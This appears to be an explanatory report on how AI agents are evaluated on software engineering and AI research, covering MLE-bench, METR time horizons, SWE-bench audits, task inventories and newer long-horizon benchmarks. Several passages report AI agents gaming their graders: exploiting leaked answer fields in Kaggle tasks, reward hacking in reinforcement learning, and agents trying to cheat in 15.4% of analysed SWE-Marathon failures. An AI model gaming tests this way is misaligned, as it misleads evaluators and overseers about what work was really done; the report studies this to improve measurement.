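# How to evaluate AI systems on real software development and AI research

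## What has been measured so far and why it falls short

Evaluating AI systems on software development and AI research means testing or observing how much of this work they can do and how much they change what people get done. The results also bear on forecasts of explosive AI progress. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that many of these forecasts assume AI systems will soon do AI research themselves. Until recently, most of the evidence came from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a common scoring rule, so that anyone can run a new system on them and compare its results with those of older systems.

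The systems in these tests are agents, which are language models that work on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line, an editor or a browser. The agent issues a command, receives the output and uses it to choose the next command. Because a language model on its own only turns one text into another, it needs software around it to carry out the commands, return the results and end the run. This software is called the scaffold, or harness. After the run, an automatic grader checks whether the agent succeeded. The grader is an ordinary program, usually a set of tests that the agent's code must pass or a formula for the error in its predictions.

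A benchmark score reflects both the model and its scaffold, and changing the scaffold can change the score a lot. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o with three scaffolds on the same machine-learning competitions. The model won medals in 8.7% of them with AIDE, a scaffold made for such competitions, but in only 4.4% and 0.8% with two general-purpose scaffolds. Part of the difference seems to be that AIDE kept prompting the model to improve its result until the 24-hour limit, while with the other two the agent tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes.

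### One task from prompt to score

MLE-bench, a benchmark from OpenAI, reuses old competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a dataset. In one chemistry task, the agent must predict the "scalar coupling constant" of pairs of atoms, which is the strength of the magnetic interaction between them. Chemists need these constants to work out a molecule's structure from magnetic resonance measurements. Quantum mechanical calculations give accurate values but can take days or weeks for a single molecule, so chemists want a fast approximation.

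The agent is told that it is working on an offline version of a Kaggle competition. It must train a model and use that model to make the predictions, and it may not label the data by hand or look at other people's solutions. The instructions also list the locations of a description file, the data and where to put the answer. The data consist of atom pairs with known constants, the position of every atom in each molecule, and further pairs without constants. Kaggle often doesn't publish the real test answers, so the benchmark's makers typically set aside a tenth of the public training data as a new test set.

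The agent then works alone for up to 24 hours on a machine with 36 virtual processors and one GPU. It can inspect the files, write a script that computes distances between atoms, train a model, check the error on pairs whose constants it already has, and revise. A local server checks whether the answer file has a valid format but doesn't reveal a score. At the end, the agent produces a table with one predicted constant for each pair.

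The grader sorts the pairs by type of coupling, computes the mean absolute error (MAE) within each type, takes the logarithm and averages over the T types:

score = (1/T) × Σ ln(MAE of each type)

A lower score is better. Because of the logarithm, a 1% cut in the error counts the same for a type with large errors as for one with small errors. Each error has a floor of one billionth to keep the formula finite, so perfect predictions score about −20.72. Another program then places the score on the final leaderboard of the human contest and applies Kaggle's medal rules. In a contest with 1,000 teams or more, bronze goes to the top 10%, silver to the top 5%, and gold to roughly the first ten places, plus a few more in very large fields. Nobody reviews the agent's code or checks whether a chemist could use the result when the medal is awarded.

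Even a task this tidy can contain mistakes. OpenAI's *MLE-bench* repository lists a known fault in this competition: one of the files with molecular structures lacks the test molecules.

### MLE-bench and RE-Bench

Chan and colleagues started from 5,673 completed Kaggle competitions, dropped those organised by ordinary users, screened the remaining 586 by hand and kept 75. They judged that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution to 22 of these in under two hours, not counting the time to train models, and that 15 would take more than ten hours. The main score is the share of attempts that win any medal. At publication in October 2024, the best combination of model and agent scaffold, OpenAI's o1-preview in AIDE, scored 16.9%. With eight attempts at each competition, it won at least one medal in 34.1% of them, so in many of the competitions where it could win a medal, it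 did so only on some attempts.

RE-Bench is the other well-known benchmark of that generation. Kirgis and colleagues describe it as seven automatically scored research-engineering problems in machine learning, built to compare agents and human experts under time limits. This comparison sets it apart from MLE-bench, which takes its human results from old leaderboards. Those contestants often had weeks or months, and many had older methods than an agent has today.

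Tasks of this sort have good reasons behind them. Kirgis and colleagues note that automatic verification makes an evaluation objective, repeatable and cheap to scale. One pass through MLE-bench still takes 1,800 GPU hours, but that is cheap compared with hiring specialists who spend days on a single piece of work. The tasks also require skills used in AI research, such as preparing large datasets, managing long training runs and finding out why a model performs badly. A poor score is therefore informative, provided that the scaffold is not to blame, because an agent that cannot do these things when given the goal and the data is unlikely to do them when it has to find both. A good score is much weaker evidence that an agent is competent at ordinary work.

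### What such tasks leave out

Chan and colleagues chose their competitions using rules that each help make grading fair but exclude a common part of real work. A competition qualified only if its description had no crucial gaps, a program could compute its metric locally, its training and test data came from the same distribution, and it had finished and was therefore unlikely to change. They acknowledge that real AI research may have no clear problem statement, and that working out the dataset and the metric is part of the problem. Using finished competitions also excludes requirements that change partway through a project.

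The tasks also lack existing code and shared history. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do on their own, makes its tasks self-contained so that they are fair to both humans and agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that most real work draws on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with a codebase. METR therefore compares success on a two-hour task with what a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours, rather than someone who knows the project. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) draws a sharper contrast, between adapting a small language model and coordinating five projects at once across a million lines of code without a clear criterion of success.

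In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) acknowledges that its suite also has no tasks with repeated exchanges between agent and human, although most human projects that last months need collaboration. It is therefore unclear whether an agent with a "three-year" score could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager or one who works alone.

The largest omission in current benchmarks may be that they don't test whether an agent can choose what to work on. A benchmark gives the agent a question and a measure of success, and the agent can then improve its score by trial and error. Kirgis and colleagues argue that an agent cannot use this procedure to come up with hypotheses worth testing, decide what evidence would settle them, or recognize that an approach has failed and it is time to start over. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*,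 likewise observe that current benchmarks concentrate on software engineering and neglect generating and ranking research ideas. They add that practical frictions make it unclear how directly benchmark gains translate into productivity.

Scores on clean tasks give some indication of performance on messy ones, because abilities tend to rise together. The METR note defends the long-run trend in its data, which spans several orders of magnitude in task length, but warns against putting much faith in the figure for any single model. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance fell substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on the automatic score alone. According to the note, there is reason to expect this gap to persist because companies can train models on anything that a program can grade. A new benchmark with an automatic grader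 therefore resembles the settings in which models have already had extensive practice, and it will overstate their performance elsewhere unless its makers achieve more realism than the companies do. Scores on clean tasks are thus reasonably good evidence that agents are improving, but weak evidence of how much real work they have taken over.

### Time horizon, contamination and reward hacking

METR's trend is based on the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. Task length here means the working time a skilled human needs. In January 2026, for example, METR put the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes.

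To compute it, METR pays professionals to do the tasks, records how long they take, and runs each agent several times on every task. It then fits a logistic curve to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the formula gives one half. The horizon at 80% follows from the same two numbers, as h divided by the β-th root of 4, which is why the METR note cautions that it is not a fully independent estimate.

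Time horizons are often misread. A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and success on individual tasks can be much more or less consistent. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. The uncertainty is also large. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and METR corrected an error in its method two months later.

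Contamination is the presence of a task or its solution in a model's training data or within its reach on the web. When Chan and colleagues showed an early version of GPT-4 the first rows of Kaggle's *Titanic* dataset, it could reproduce several of the following rows from memory. To test whether contamination affected their results, they rewrote all 75 task descriptions to disguise their source. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of the disguised competitions and 8.5% of the originals. This suggests that recognising the competitions did little to raise GPT-4o's score, but the same may not be true of later models, which may have trained on more of the public discussion of winning solutions.

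Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting the grader or the setup instead of doing the intended work. In one MLE-bench competition, agents predict which requests for a free pizza succeed. One data field names the giver where known, so an agent that uses it can make perfect predictions without learning anything about requests. OpenAI lists four competitions whose files leak answers in ways like this. It has postponed the repairs to avoid invalidating earlier entries, and it marks entries whose developers report using the leaks. METR flags suspicious runs by program and by hand, and several people then review them. Automatic grading at this level therefore needs a fair amount of human labour.

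### How quickly the scores rose

The best entry on OpenAI's MLE-bench leaderboard won medals in 17.1% of competitions in October 2024. The best score rose to 36.4% by September 2025 and 61.3% by February 2026, excluding entries that used leaked answers. Later in 2026, *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reported 70.7% within the standard 24 hours and 76.0%, or 57 of 75 competitions, within 48 hours. Chan and colleagues had chosen this measure to be demanding, and counted only nine people who had ever won medals in 75 Kaggle competitions.

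These numbers are not directly comparable because the entries differ in hardware, running time and the amount of scaffolding around the model. Chen and colleagues also ran their agent only once for each time limit, although OpenAI recommends at least three runs. Medals are a coarse measure too. *MLE-World* (2026) used 17 of the tasks and recorded no gold medals on 12 of them, while more than half of all golds came from a single contest with only 50 teams. Still, the rise from 17% to above 70% in about two years would remain large after any plausible correction. METR has had similar trouble keeping its tasks hard enough for new models. METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, and now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

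### From scores to real work

Once most new systems nearly complete a benchmark, it is no longer useful for comparing them. The money earned and medals won on benchmarks also don't measure what happens in a software team or a laboratory. Three questions remain. How can task sets be improved to include long projects, vague goals and existing code? How can studies of AI tools in actual use show whether success on such tasks carries over to real work? And which missing abilities would change real output if agents gained them?

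Newer benchmarks still use automatic grading but have longer and larger tasks. In other evaluations, experts grade the work. Maintainers, who decide which changes enter a software project, review agents' proposed changes (pull requests). In shadow evaluations, researchers grade an agent's attempt at the question of their own unpublished paper. Deployment studies use trials or observation to study people who use AI tools in their own work. Some of these studies estimate uplift, the change in a person's speed or output that comes from having the tools. AI companies also keep records of how much their own research already depends on their models.

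## What the work consists of, from interviews and task inventories

It is hard to judge how much of AI research a benchmark covers without a description of what AI researchers do. Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, has produced two such descriptions: a set of interviews with researchers in 2024 and a detailed list of their tasks in June 2026.

### Eight researchers in 2024

For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for an hour each. Four had helped develop large language models, at leading companies or on major open-source projects. The others worked on model architectures, on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), or on improving models after their main training. Owen recruited them through publications, personal contacts and referrals. Such a small sample can show how opinions differ, but it gives little evidence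 of how common each opinion is.

The participants described research as a loop in which they form a hypothesis, design an experiment, run it and analyse the result. Each step can start a smaller loop. For example, a researcher who hits a bug while building an experiment has to guess the cause and devise a test of that guess. Six of the eight participants stressed that planning is vital to a project, although it seems to take little dedicated time. All eight said engineering and debugging take a lot of time.

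They named five abilities that AI systems lacked and would need in order to automate this work.

| Missing ability | Example from the interviews | Participants who named it | Of these, expected substantial improvement within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | An agent reports that a new method failed, and nobody knows whether the method or the agent's code was at fault | 4 | 2 |
| Open-ended planning | Raise a model's score from 75% to 80%, with no instructions on how | 4 | 2 |
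| Long-context reasoning | Make use of a whole code repository, and not merely fit it into the model's input | 3 | 1 |
| Deep reasoning | Find a programming abstraction that suits both deep learning and the hardware | 2 | 0 |
| Novelty | Invent training methods that work only at very large scale | 2 | 0 |

Reliability matters because someone has to check unreliable work. Suppose a task takes a person T hours, the agent succeeds with probability p, and checking its work takes r hours. If the person redoes every failure from scratch, delegating the task takes r + (1 − p)T hours of their time on average, so it saves time only when r < pT. With an eight-hour task and an agent that succeeds half the time, the check must take less than four hours. Meeting that limit is easy for code with good tests, but much harder for an experiment with a negative result, where checking the agent's work may mean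 repeating most of it.

The two participants who named novelty pointed out that a lot of research work never appears in papers, and so may be missing from training data. One spent much of their time on faults in large computing clusters. Two participants doubted that handing the coding to agents would help, even if the agents did it well, because writing an experiment yourself is part of understanding its results. Three thought companies might prefer to use scarce computing power for experiments and larger models rather than for running agents.

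### The tests they asked for, and what has changed since

Owen showed the participants two sample tests. In one, an agent had to replace a language model's attention mechanism, which relates each word in a text to the others, with a sparse version that saves computation by skipping most pairs of words. It then had to retrain the model briefly and measure its performance. In the other, the agent had to fix a timing error in code for a graphics processor. Five participants thought an agent that could do the first kind of work would significantly accelerate AI research, and six thought the same of the second. One said the first would automate 60% of their time, while another estimated "hours or days in a multi-month project".

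The two participants who were most pessimistic about automation also expected the least from an agent that could pass these tests. They may therefore have agreed with the others about how quickly AI would improve, but disagreed about whether well-defined coding tasks hold research back, which a higher benchmark score cannot show.

Owen asked participants how they would measure the automation of AI research. Five suggested studying how much more productive researchers become with AI tools. Four wanted tests of agents to include many variations of each task, so that success on one familiar example wouldn't count for too much. Two wanted more attention to reliability, for example by comparing an agent's average performance with its best. One proposed dividing a task into perhaps 15 steps and grading each separately to reveal partial progress. Three wanted tests of laborious work such as "babysitting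 training runs", and two wanted tests of the hardest work, such as improving a system when nothing is obviously wrong with it.

AI systems have already passed the more cautious forecasts. Six of the participants mostly expected better assistants by 2029, with few if any significant tasks fully automated. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's systems can already carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is OpenAI's own measurement, and people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Even so, it is close to what the two most optimistic participants expected by 2029. AI systems have also become much better at reproducing published results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that scores on CORE-Bench, a benchmark of this skill,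 rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

All eight participants correctly expected AI to take over coding and debugging before it took over forming hypotheses or analysing results. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made most of the decisions about how to do it.

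Models may also be getting better at planning. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal Anthropic experiment that compared the model's choice of next step with a researcher's at difficult points in real projects. The model's choice held up 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This is weak evidence about whether a model could plan a whole project, because choosing the next step in an established project is only part of open-ended planning, and difficult points are where the researcher's own choice is most likely to have been poor. But it does suggest that models can now do some planning.

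### Why the existing list of occupations is too coarse

Economists usually study automation by task rather than by occupation, because a job can survive while some of its tasks disappear. Their standard source is O\*NET, a US database of the tasks and skills in about 1,000 occupations. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026) reviewed 19 major studies of AI's effect on work and found that most relied heavily on O\*NET.

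Its closest match to a researcher at an AI company is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", with 15 tasks. The first is "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI objects that this could describe almost everything an AI engineer does. If agents wrote all the code for experiments while people still chose every experiment, a single rating for this task would not show which part was automated.

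Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho therefore drew up a list for AI research alone, based on earlier literature and brainstorming. Epoch AI published it in a newsletter of informal pieces that represent only their authors' views. The list has more than sixty tasks in six phases, which OpenAI summarises as follows when it sorts its own researchers' use of agents:

- **Decide:** what to work on, what to continue, and where to put resources.
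- **Design:** research ideas and engineering specifications.
- **Build:** code and datasets.
- **Run:** training and evaluation runs, hardware, and the systems that serve models to users.
- **Analyse:** experiments, models, their deployment, and work from outside the company.
- **Communicate:** findings, feedback, status and decisions.

Each phase has inputs and outputs. The Run phase, for example, might start with a benchmark and its supporting software and end with final results. The authors also rated how far they think current AI systems automate each task.

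| Level | Name | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | "AI adds nothing" |
| 1 | Marginal | "occasionally convenient for lookups, brainstorming, or polishing writeups", with no change in how the work is done or who does it |
| 2 | Assists | "meaningful speed ups or improvements to parts of the task"; the human mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI does "large chunks under close human direction"; the human still makes the calls and joins the pieces together |
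| 4 | Leads | AI completes "most of the task end to end from a high-level ask"; the human supervises, corrects the course and approves the output |
| 5 | Autonomous | "end to end with little or no human involvement" |

The scale describes the division of labour but doesn't measure the quality of the work or how much faster it gets done. A task could reach level 4 without any gain in research output if supervising the AI took as long as doing the task. The levels are ranks without equal distances between them, so an average of 3.2 across tasks has no clear meaning. The share of tasks at or above a given level is easier to interpret. Anthropic used the scale this way when it reported that its model Claude leads about a quarter of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

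### Monitoring a training run

The three subcategories of Run are monitoring runs, keeping large computing clusters healthy, and keeping the systems that serve models to users reliable. Epoch AI defines monitoring as watching training and evaluation runs in progress, catching problems as they emerge, and correcting the runs.

Monitoring experiments consists largely of reading logs and curves. In Owen's study, participants who worked on large experiments described checking progress, looking for cluster faults, and making sure that runs didn't fail midway. Those who worked on small experiments barely mentioned any of this.

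Catching a problem takes more judgement, because a run can go wrong without stopping. In ordinary training, the main curve is the loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, which should fall. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its outputs, the main curve is the average reward. According to *The post-training instrument cluster*, a guide to such measurements, reward takes much more care to interpret than loss. A rising reward can mean the model is getting better at the task or that it is reward hacking. Microsoft (2026) adds that failures in long runs of this kind often build up gradually and become visible only when few options for recovery remain.

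To restore the run, the engineer must choose whether to restart from an earlier saved copy of the model, replace a faulty machine, change a setting, or wait for the disturbance to pass. Restarting discards the work done since the last copy, but waiting may waste even more.

The following examples are the author's own and show how the automation levels would apply here. At level 2, an AI system summarises the night's logs for an engineer to read. At level 3, the engineer asks it to find the cause of a sudden rise in the loss, then decides what to do with the answer. At level 4, it has a general instruction to keep the run healthy, so it finds the fault and prepares a restart for the engineer to approve. At level 5, it restarts the run without waiting for approval.

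Owen's participants suggested a test in which an agent must recognise that a run is in a bad state and propose a fix. A test designer could replay logs of old runs, both healthy and unhealthy, and measure how quickly the agent flags problems and how often it raises false alarms. An agent that checks a 30-day run every hour makes 720 checks, so with a false-alarm rate of 1% it would call an engineer needlessly about seven times. Replayed logs can't show whether a proposed fix would have worked, because they contain only what happened after the engineers' original choice. Testing the fix requires breaking a real run and letting the agent repair it, which takes far more computing power.

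### Seven benchmarks on the six phases

With a list of phases, we can also see which parts of the work existing benchmarks cover. The table below maps seven benchmarks to Epoch AI's phases, though the mapping is our own. "Main" means the score depends directly on what the agent produces in that phase. "Part" means the agent has to do some work of that kind, but the score reflects it only indirectly.

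MLE-bench is the set of Kaggle competitions described earlier, and RE-Bench is the set of research-engineering problems. Owen describes four of the others as they stood in 2024. In SWE-bench, the agent must fix reported problems in real software projects. ML-Bench has tasks from the instruction files of machine-learning projects. MLAgentBench has 13 machine-learning tasks, from image classification to open research problems. METR's suite included building an AI for a board game and replicating a paper. According to Anthropic, CORE-Bench gives the agent the code and data behind a published paper, and the agent must rerun everything and confirm the results.

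| Benchmark | Decide | Design | Build | Run | Analyse | Communicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | – | – | main | – | – | – |
| ML-Bench | – | – | main | part | – | – |
| MLAgentBench | – | part | main | part | part | – |
| MLE-bench | – | part | main | part | part | – |
| RE-Bench | – | part | main | part | part | – |
| METR's task suite | – | part | main | part | part | – |
| CORE-Bench | – | – | part | main | part | – |

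Many of the benchmarks cover Build, but they mostly test coding. They generally supply the data, although one of Owen's participants said that creating and selecting datasets takes a lot of research effort. The Run entries cover small jobs that the agent starts itself. None of the seven benchmarks tests whether an agent can keep a large cluster working or rescue someone else's training run.

Decide is empty because the benchmark makers choose the question in advance. Communicate is empty because a program can check a file of answers far more easily than it can check whether a colleague understood a report. The gap in Decide is more serious because the interviewees put so much weight on early planning. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also judges existing benchmarks insufficient for measuring or forecasting the automation of AI research.

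Some of these placements are debatable. CORE-Bench could move from Run to Analyse, since Analyse includes studying outside work. That would leave Run with no main entry, but Decide and Communicate would still be empty.

### Six ways to make a task set more diverse

Tasks in a set can differ in the phase of work they cover. The interviews and the comparison above suggest five more dimensions: length, clarity of the goal, size of the existing system, need for other people, and amount of computing required. The sparse-attention test is a useful starting point for all five because it is short, has a clear goal, and needs little computing.

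A designer could change the phase by asking the agent which of several attention mechanisms deserves a month of work, instead of asking it to build one. They could change the length by asking it to implement and compare the main variants in the literature. One of Owen's participants had spent at least a month on such work. To make the goal less clear, they could ask the agent to make the model better on long documents and let it choose the method and a suitable measure. To make the existing system larger, they could ask for the same change in a codebase where it affects many other components.

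The need for help from other people is harder to build into a test. The same participant described questions that held up projects, and papers that nobody could reproduce without more information about the data. A test designer could leave a necessary fact out of the task and give it to a colleague, played by a person or another model, so that the agent has to think of asking for it.

The amount of compute each attempt needs affects which skills a task tests, as well as the price of the test. If an attempt takes a minute, an agent can try hundreds of ideas and keep the best, but if it takes a week on a large cluster, the agent has to predict which idea will work. One suggestion from the interviews was to test this kind of prediction by asking an agent to forecast large-scale results from small experiments. The test needs only modest compute, but it depends on someone having already done the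 large run and kept the result private.

In real work these dimensions tend to vary together, and long projects are often also vague and expensive. If an agent fails on such a project, we can't tell from the failure alone which feature caused it. Changing one feature of a base task at a time would show which changes hurt the agent most. This is feasible because it needs only 11 kinds of task, counting the base task. Testing every combination of six phases and just two settings on each of the other five dimensions would need 6 × 2⁵ = 192 kinds, nearly as many as the 228 individual tasks in METR's whole suite. Changing one feature at a time would miss difficulties that arise only in combination, so a set should also include a few whole projects that are hard in several ways at once.

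### Problems with task lists

Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective". METR (2026) reviewed the survey of model use in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its small sample, the framing and coarseness of its questions, and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such surveys. A more detailed list of tasks makes the questions less coarse but doesn't improve calibration. Ratings would be more convincing if several people made them separately, published how often they agreed, and checked a sample against records of who had done the work.

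The share of automated tasks also depends on how the list divides the work. If AI leads 3 of 10 tasks, the share is 30%. Splitting one of those three into four smaller tasks, all still led by AI, raises the share to 6 of 13, or 46%. Splitting one of the other seven into four lowers it to 3 of 13, or 23%, even though the work is the same in all three cases. Epoch AI split a task when its parts would plausibly be automated at very different times, and used finer divisions for work that involves research taste. Both choices are sensible for spotting what is missing, but they make the measure of automation depend partly on a forecast of it. The share can still show a trend if the list stays fixed, or if researchers weight each task by the hours people spent on it at the start.

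A list also leaves out the connections between tasks. HumRRO, a research organisation two of whose staff co-wrote the O*NET review, criticises the field for concentrating on tasks more than on broader models of job performance. To take an example from the interviews, if a researcher comes to understand an experiment by writing the code, automating Build may make Analyse harder. Past attempts to predict automation from task ratings also give little reason for confidence. Owen estimates that such methods explained perhaps 1–10% of the changes in hiring and wages in earlier waves of automation.

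The most basic objection to a task list based on human work is that AI systems may not do research the way people do. Epoch AI acknowledges that such a list could then miss the important changes entirely. Its example is a memo summarising key results, which AI systems may not need if they can share information in another way. Similarly, if experiments became cheap enough, a system with poor judgement about what to work on might make up for it by testing a thousand ideas where a person would pick one. Its rating for choosing experiments would stay low while research sped up. That approach is too expensive today for training frontier models, but not for many smaller questions in AI research. Anyone using a task list to watch for faster progress therefore also needs a measure of results that doesn't depend on how the work was done, such as how much computing power it takes to reach a given level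 of performance.

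## Benchmarks of longer and larger software tasks

Benchmarks cover coding better than any other part of AI research, and many of them follow the design of SWE-bench. OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench and its successor show what can go wrong when designers turn old code changes into tests. Several newer benchmarks use longer tasks and purpose-built graders instead.

### How SWE-bench turns a past change into a test

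SWE-bench, released in 2023, draws its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each task comes from an issue (a bug report or feature request) and the pull request that resolved it. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the pull request, and has to change the code to resolve the issue.

The tests used to grade the agent also come from the original pull request, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Some of them fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. Others pass both before and after the fix, so they show whether the agent has broken anything else. The agent can't see the tests and gets credit only if its code passes all of them.

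This gives designers a realistic problem, a working solution and a grader with little effort. But the developer wrote the tests to check one particular change, so other correct changes may fail them. One task comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The issue is a request for diagrams of a program to include its type hints, which are notes about what kind of value a variable holds. The developer who fixed it put part of the solution in a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests load that function by name. The name doesn't appear in the issue, so an agent with a correct solution can fail before the tests check any diagrams.

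Tests can also cover more than the task describes. A pull request to SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three issues with one function. The resulting SWE-bench task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described issue but failed the tests for the other two.

### OpenAI's two audits

In 2024, OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified. For the 2026 audit, it re-examined 138 of these that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details of one particular implementation. In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour the task description didn't mention,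 and 5.1% had other problems.

The audit covered only 138 tasks that a model often failed, so the share of faulty tasks in the whole benchmark is probably lower. It found about 82 faulty tasks, which means at least about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty. Selecting tasks this way also made the audit unlikely to find tests that accept wrong solutions.

If no model could solve the faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. But models can sometimes pass a faulty test from memory, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't clearly specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes.

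OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce parts of the original fixes or task descriptions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave exact details of one fix when given only the task's ID number. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that also takes its tasks from past code changes.

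OpenAI withdrew that recommendation later in 2026. Scores on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents with access to the code investigated them, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each task and together judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

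At that rate, only 70% of the tasks are sound, so a score of 80.3% must include at least ten percentage points from broken tasks. Some of those passes may come from lenient tests, which were the problem the engineers named most often for 9.4% of tasks. Others may come from memory or a lucky guess.

Handwritten tests of what the software does seem to grade runs much more accurately than tests inherited from pull requests. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu et al., 2026) cites an audit in which an AI judge re-examined graded runs. The judge disagreed with the inherited tests 32.4% of the time, but with the handwritten tests only 1.4% of the time. The judge can be wrong too, but its errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

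### Three benchmarks with longer tasks

Three benchmarks from 2026 use longer tasks and graders written for the purpose: SWE-Marathon, LongCLI-Bench and Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench.

| | SWE-Marathon | LongCLI-Bench | Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 20 | 20 | 46 |
| Source | Proposals from 11 engineers, based on open-source and research code | 958 course assignments and 50 real workflows, heavily filtered | 120 candidates, some adapted from older benchmarks |
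| Human time per task | 40 to 400 hours, estimated | Over 1,000 minutes on average | Not stated |
| Agent's time | Limit of 2 to 10 hours | 9 to 30 minutes used on average | Limit of 90 minutes |
| Main score | All or nothing | All or nothing, plus step scores | Weighted subtasks, with a pass at 0.95 |
| Best result | Under 30% | 16.7% | 28.3% |

***SWE-Marathon*** (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collects tasks that are closer to whole projects than to bug fixes. In one, the agent builds a C compiler, and the grader compares its behaviour with that of an established compiler in 896 tests. In another, the agent builds a workplace chat service like Slack. Programs test the service's functions and its recovery from crashes, then an AI agent clicks through the interface to judge whether a person could use it. The lower of the two results counts, so a working service with a broken interface fails.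 Most tasks come with visible tests that the agent can use during development, but the grader uses stricter hidden ones.

Each of 13 combinations of model and scaffold ran five times on every task, for 1,300 runs in total. The average run used 27.2 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. This figure is a poor guide to the size of the tasks, because about 99.5% of the tokens were input, and the scaffold resends the model's instructions and much of the earlier work at every step. Token use also depends heavily on the scaffold. GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens per run in one scaffold and 4.8 million in another.

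Desai and colleagues also sorted 526 failures by cause. The agent's code didn't work in 41.6% of them, and the agent ran out of time in 31.4%. It tried to cheat in 15.4%, stopped too early in 7.6%, and failed to check its work properly in 4.0%. The analysis covers only half of the tasks, and GPT-5.5, one of the models under test, assigned the causes. Agents didn't know their time limits, which may have led some to plan badly.

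To build *LongCLI-Bench*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's coding agent Codex on university assignments and discarded those that it handled well or that were hard to grade consistently. The remaining tasks, including some from real research and engineering work, involve building a program from scratch, adding features, fixing bugs or restructuring code. The average project has 104 files and more than 15,000 lines. The researchers wrote the tests from the requirements alone, without using their own solution, to avoid the problem seen in the pylint task.

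The best agents, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code, completed 16.7% of their attempts (10 out of 60). GPT-5.3-Codex completed 9, so the ranking at the top means little. For all but one of the systems tested, at least 40% of attempts completed less than 30% of the required steps. Feng and colleagues read 50 failed runs and found agents repeating the same failed command, blaming the code for faults in the computing environment, and breaking features that had worked before.

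When Claude Opus 4.6 received a human plan without any code, its pass rate rose from 16.7% to 58.3%. With no plan but the chance to see its test results and try again, it reached 55.0%, though this took almost three times as long as working from the plan. Planning is therefore one obstacle, as many of Owen's interviewees expected, but the agent could do much of the work without a human plan once it knew what was wrong. The plan and the test results may also have revealed requirements that the agent had misunderstood.

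**Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench** (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 46 tasks, including software repair, games, scientific computing, and image and sound analysis. Many start from a complete but deliberately broken project. Most of the score comes from hidden cases with awkward inputs, such as renamed fields, missing values or rotated images, so an agent can't score well by fixing only the visible examples.

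xAI's Grok 4.5 did best of the 17 models, passing 13 of the 46 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 passed seven each. Most failed runs, 518 by the authors' count, ran out of time. The authors put this at 79% of unresolved runs, but their totals of 782 runs and 50 passes imply 71%. A slightly longer limit probably wouldn't have turned many of these runs into passes, since timed-out runs earned on average only 0.10 to 0.35 of the available credit, depending on the model.

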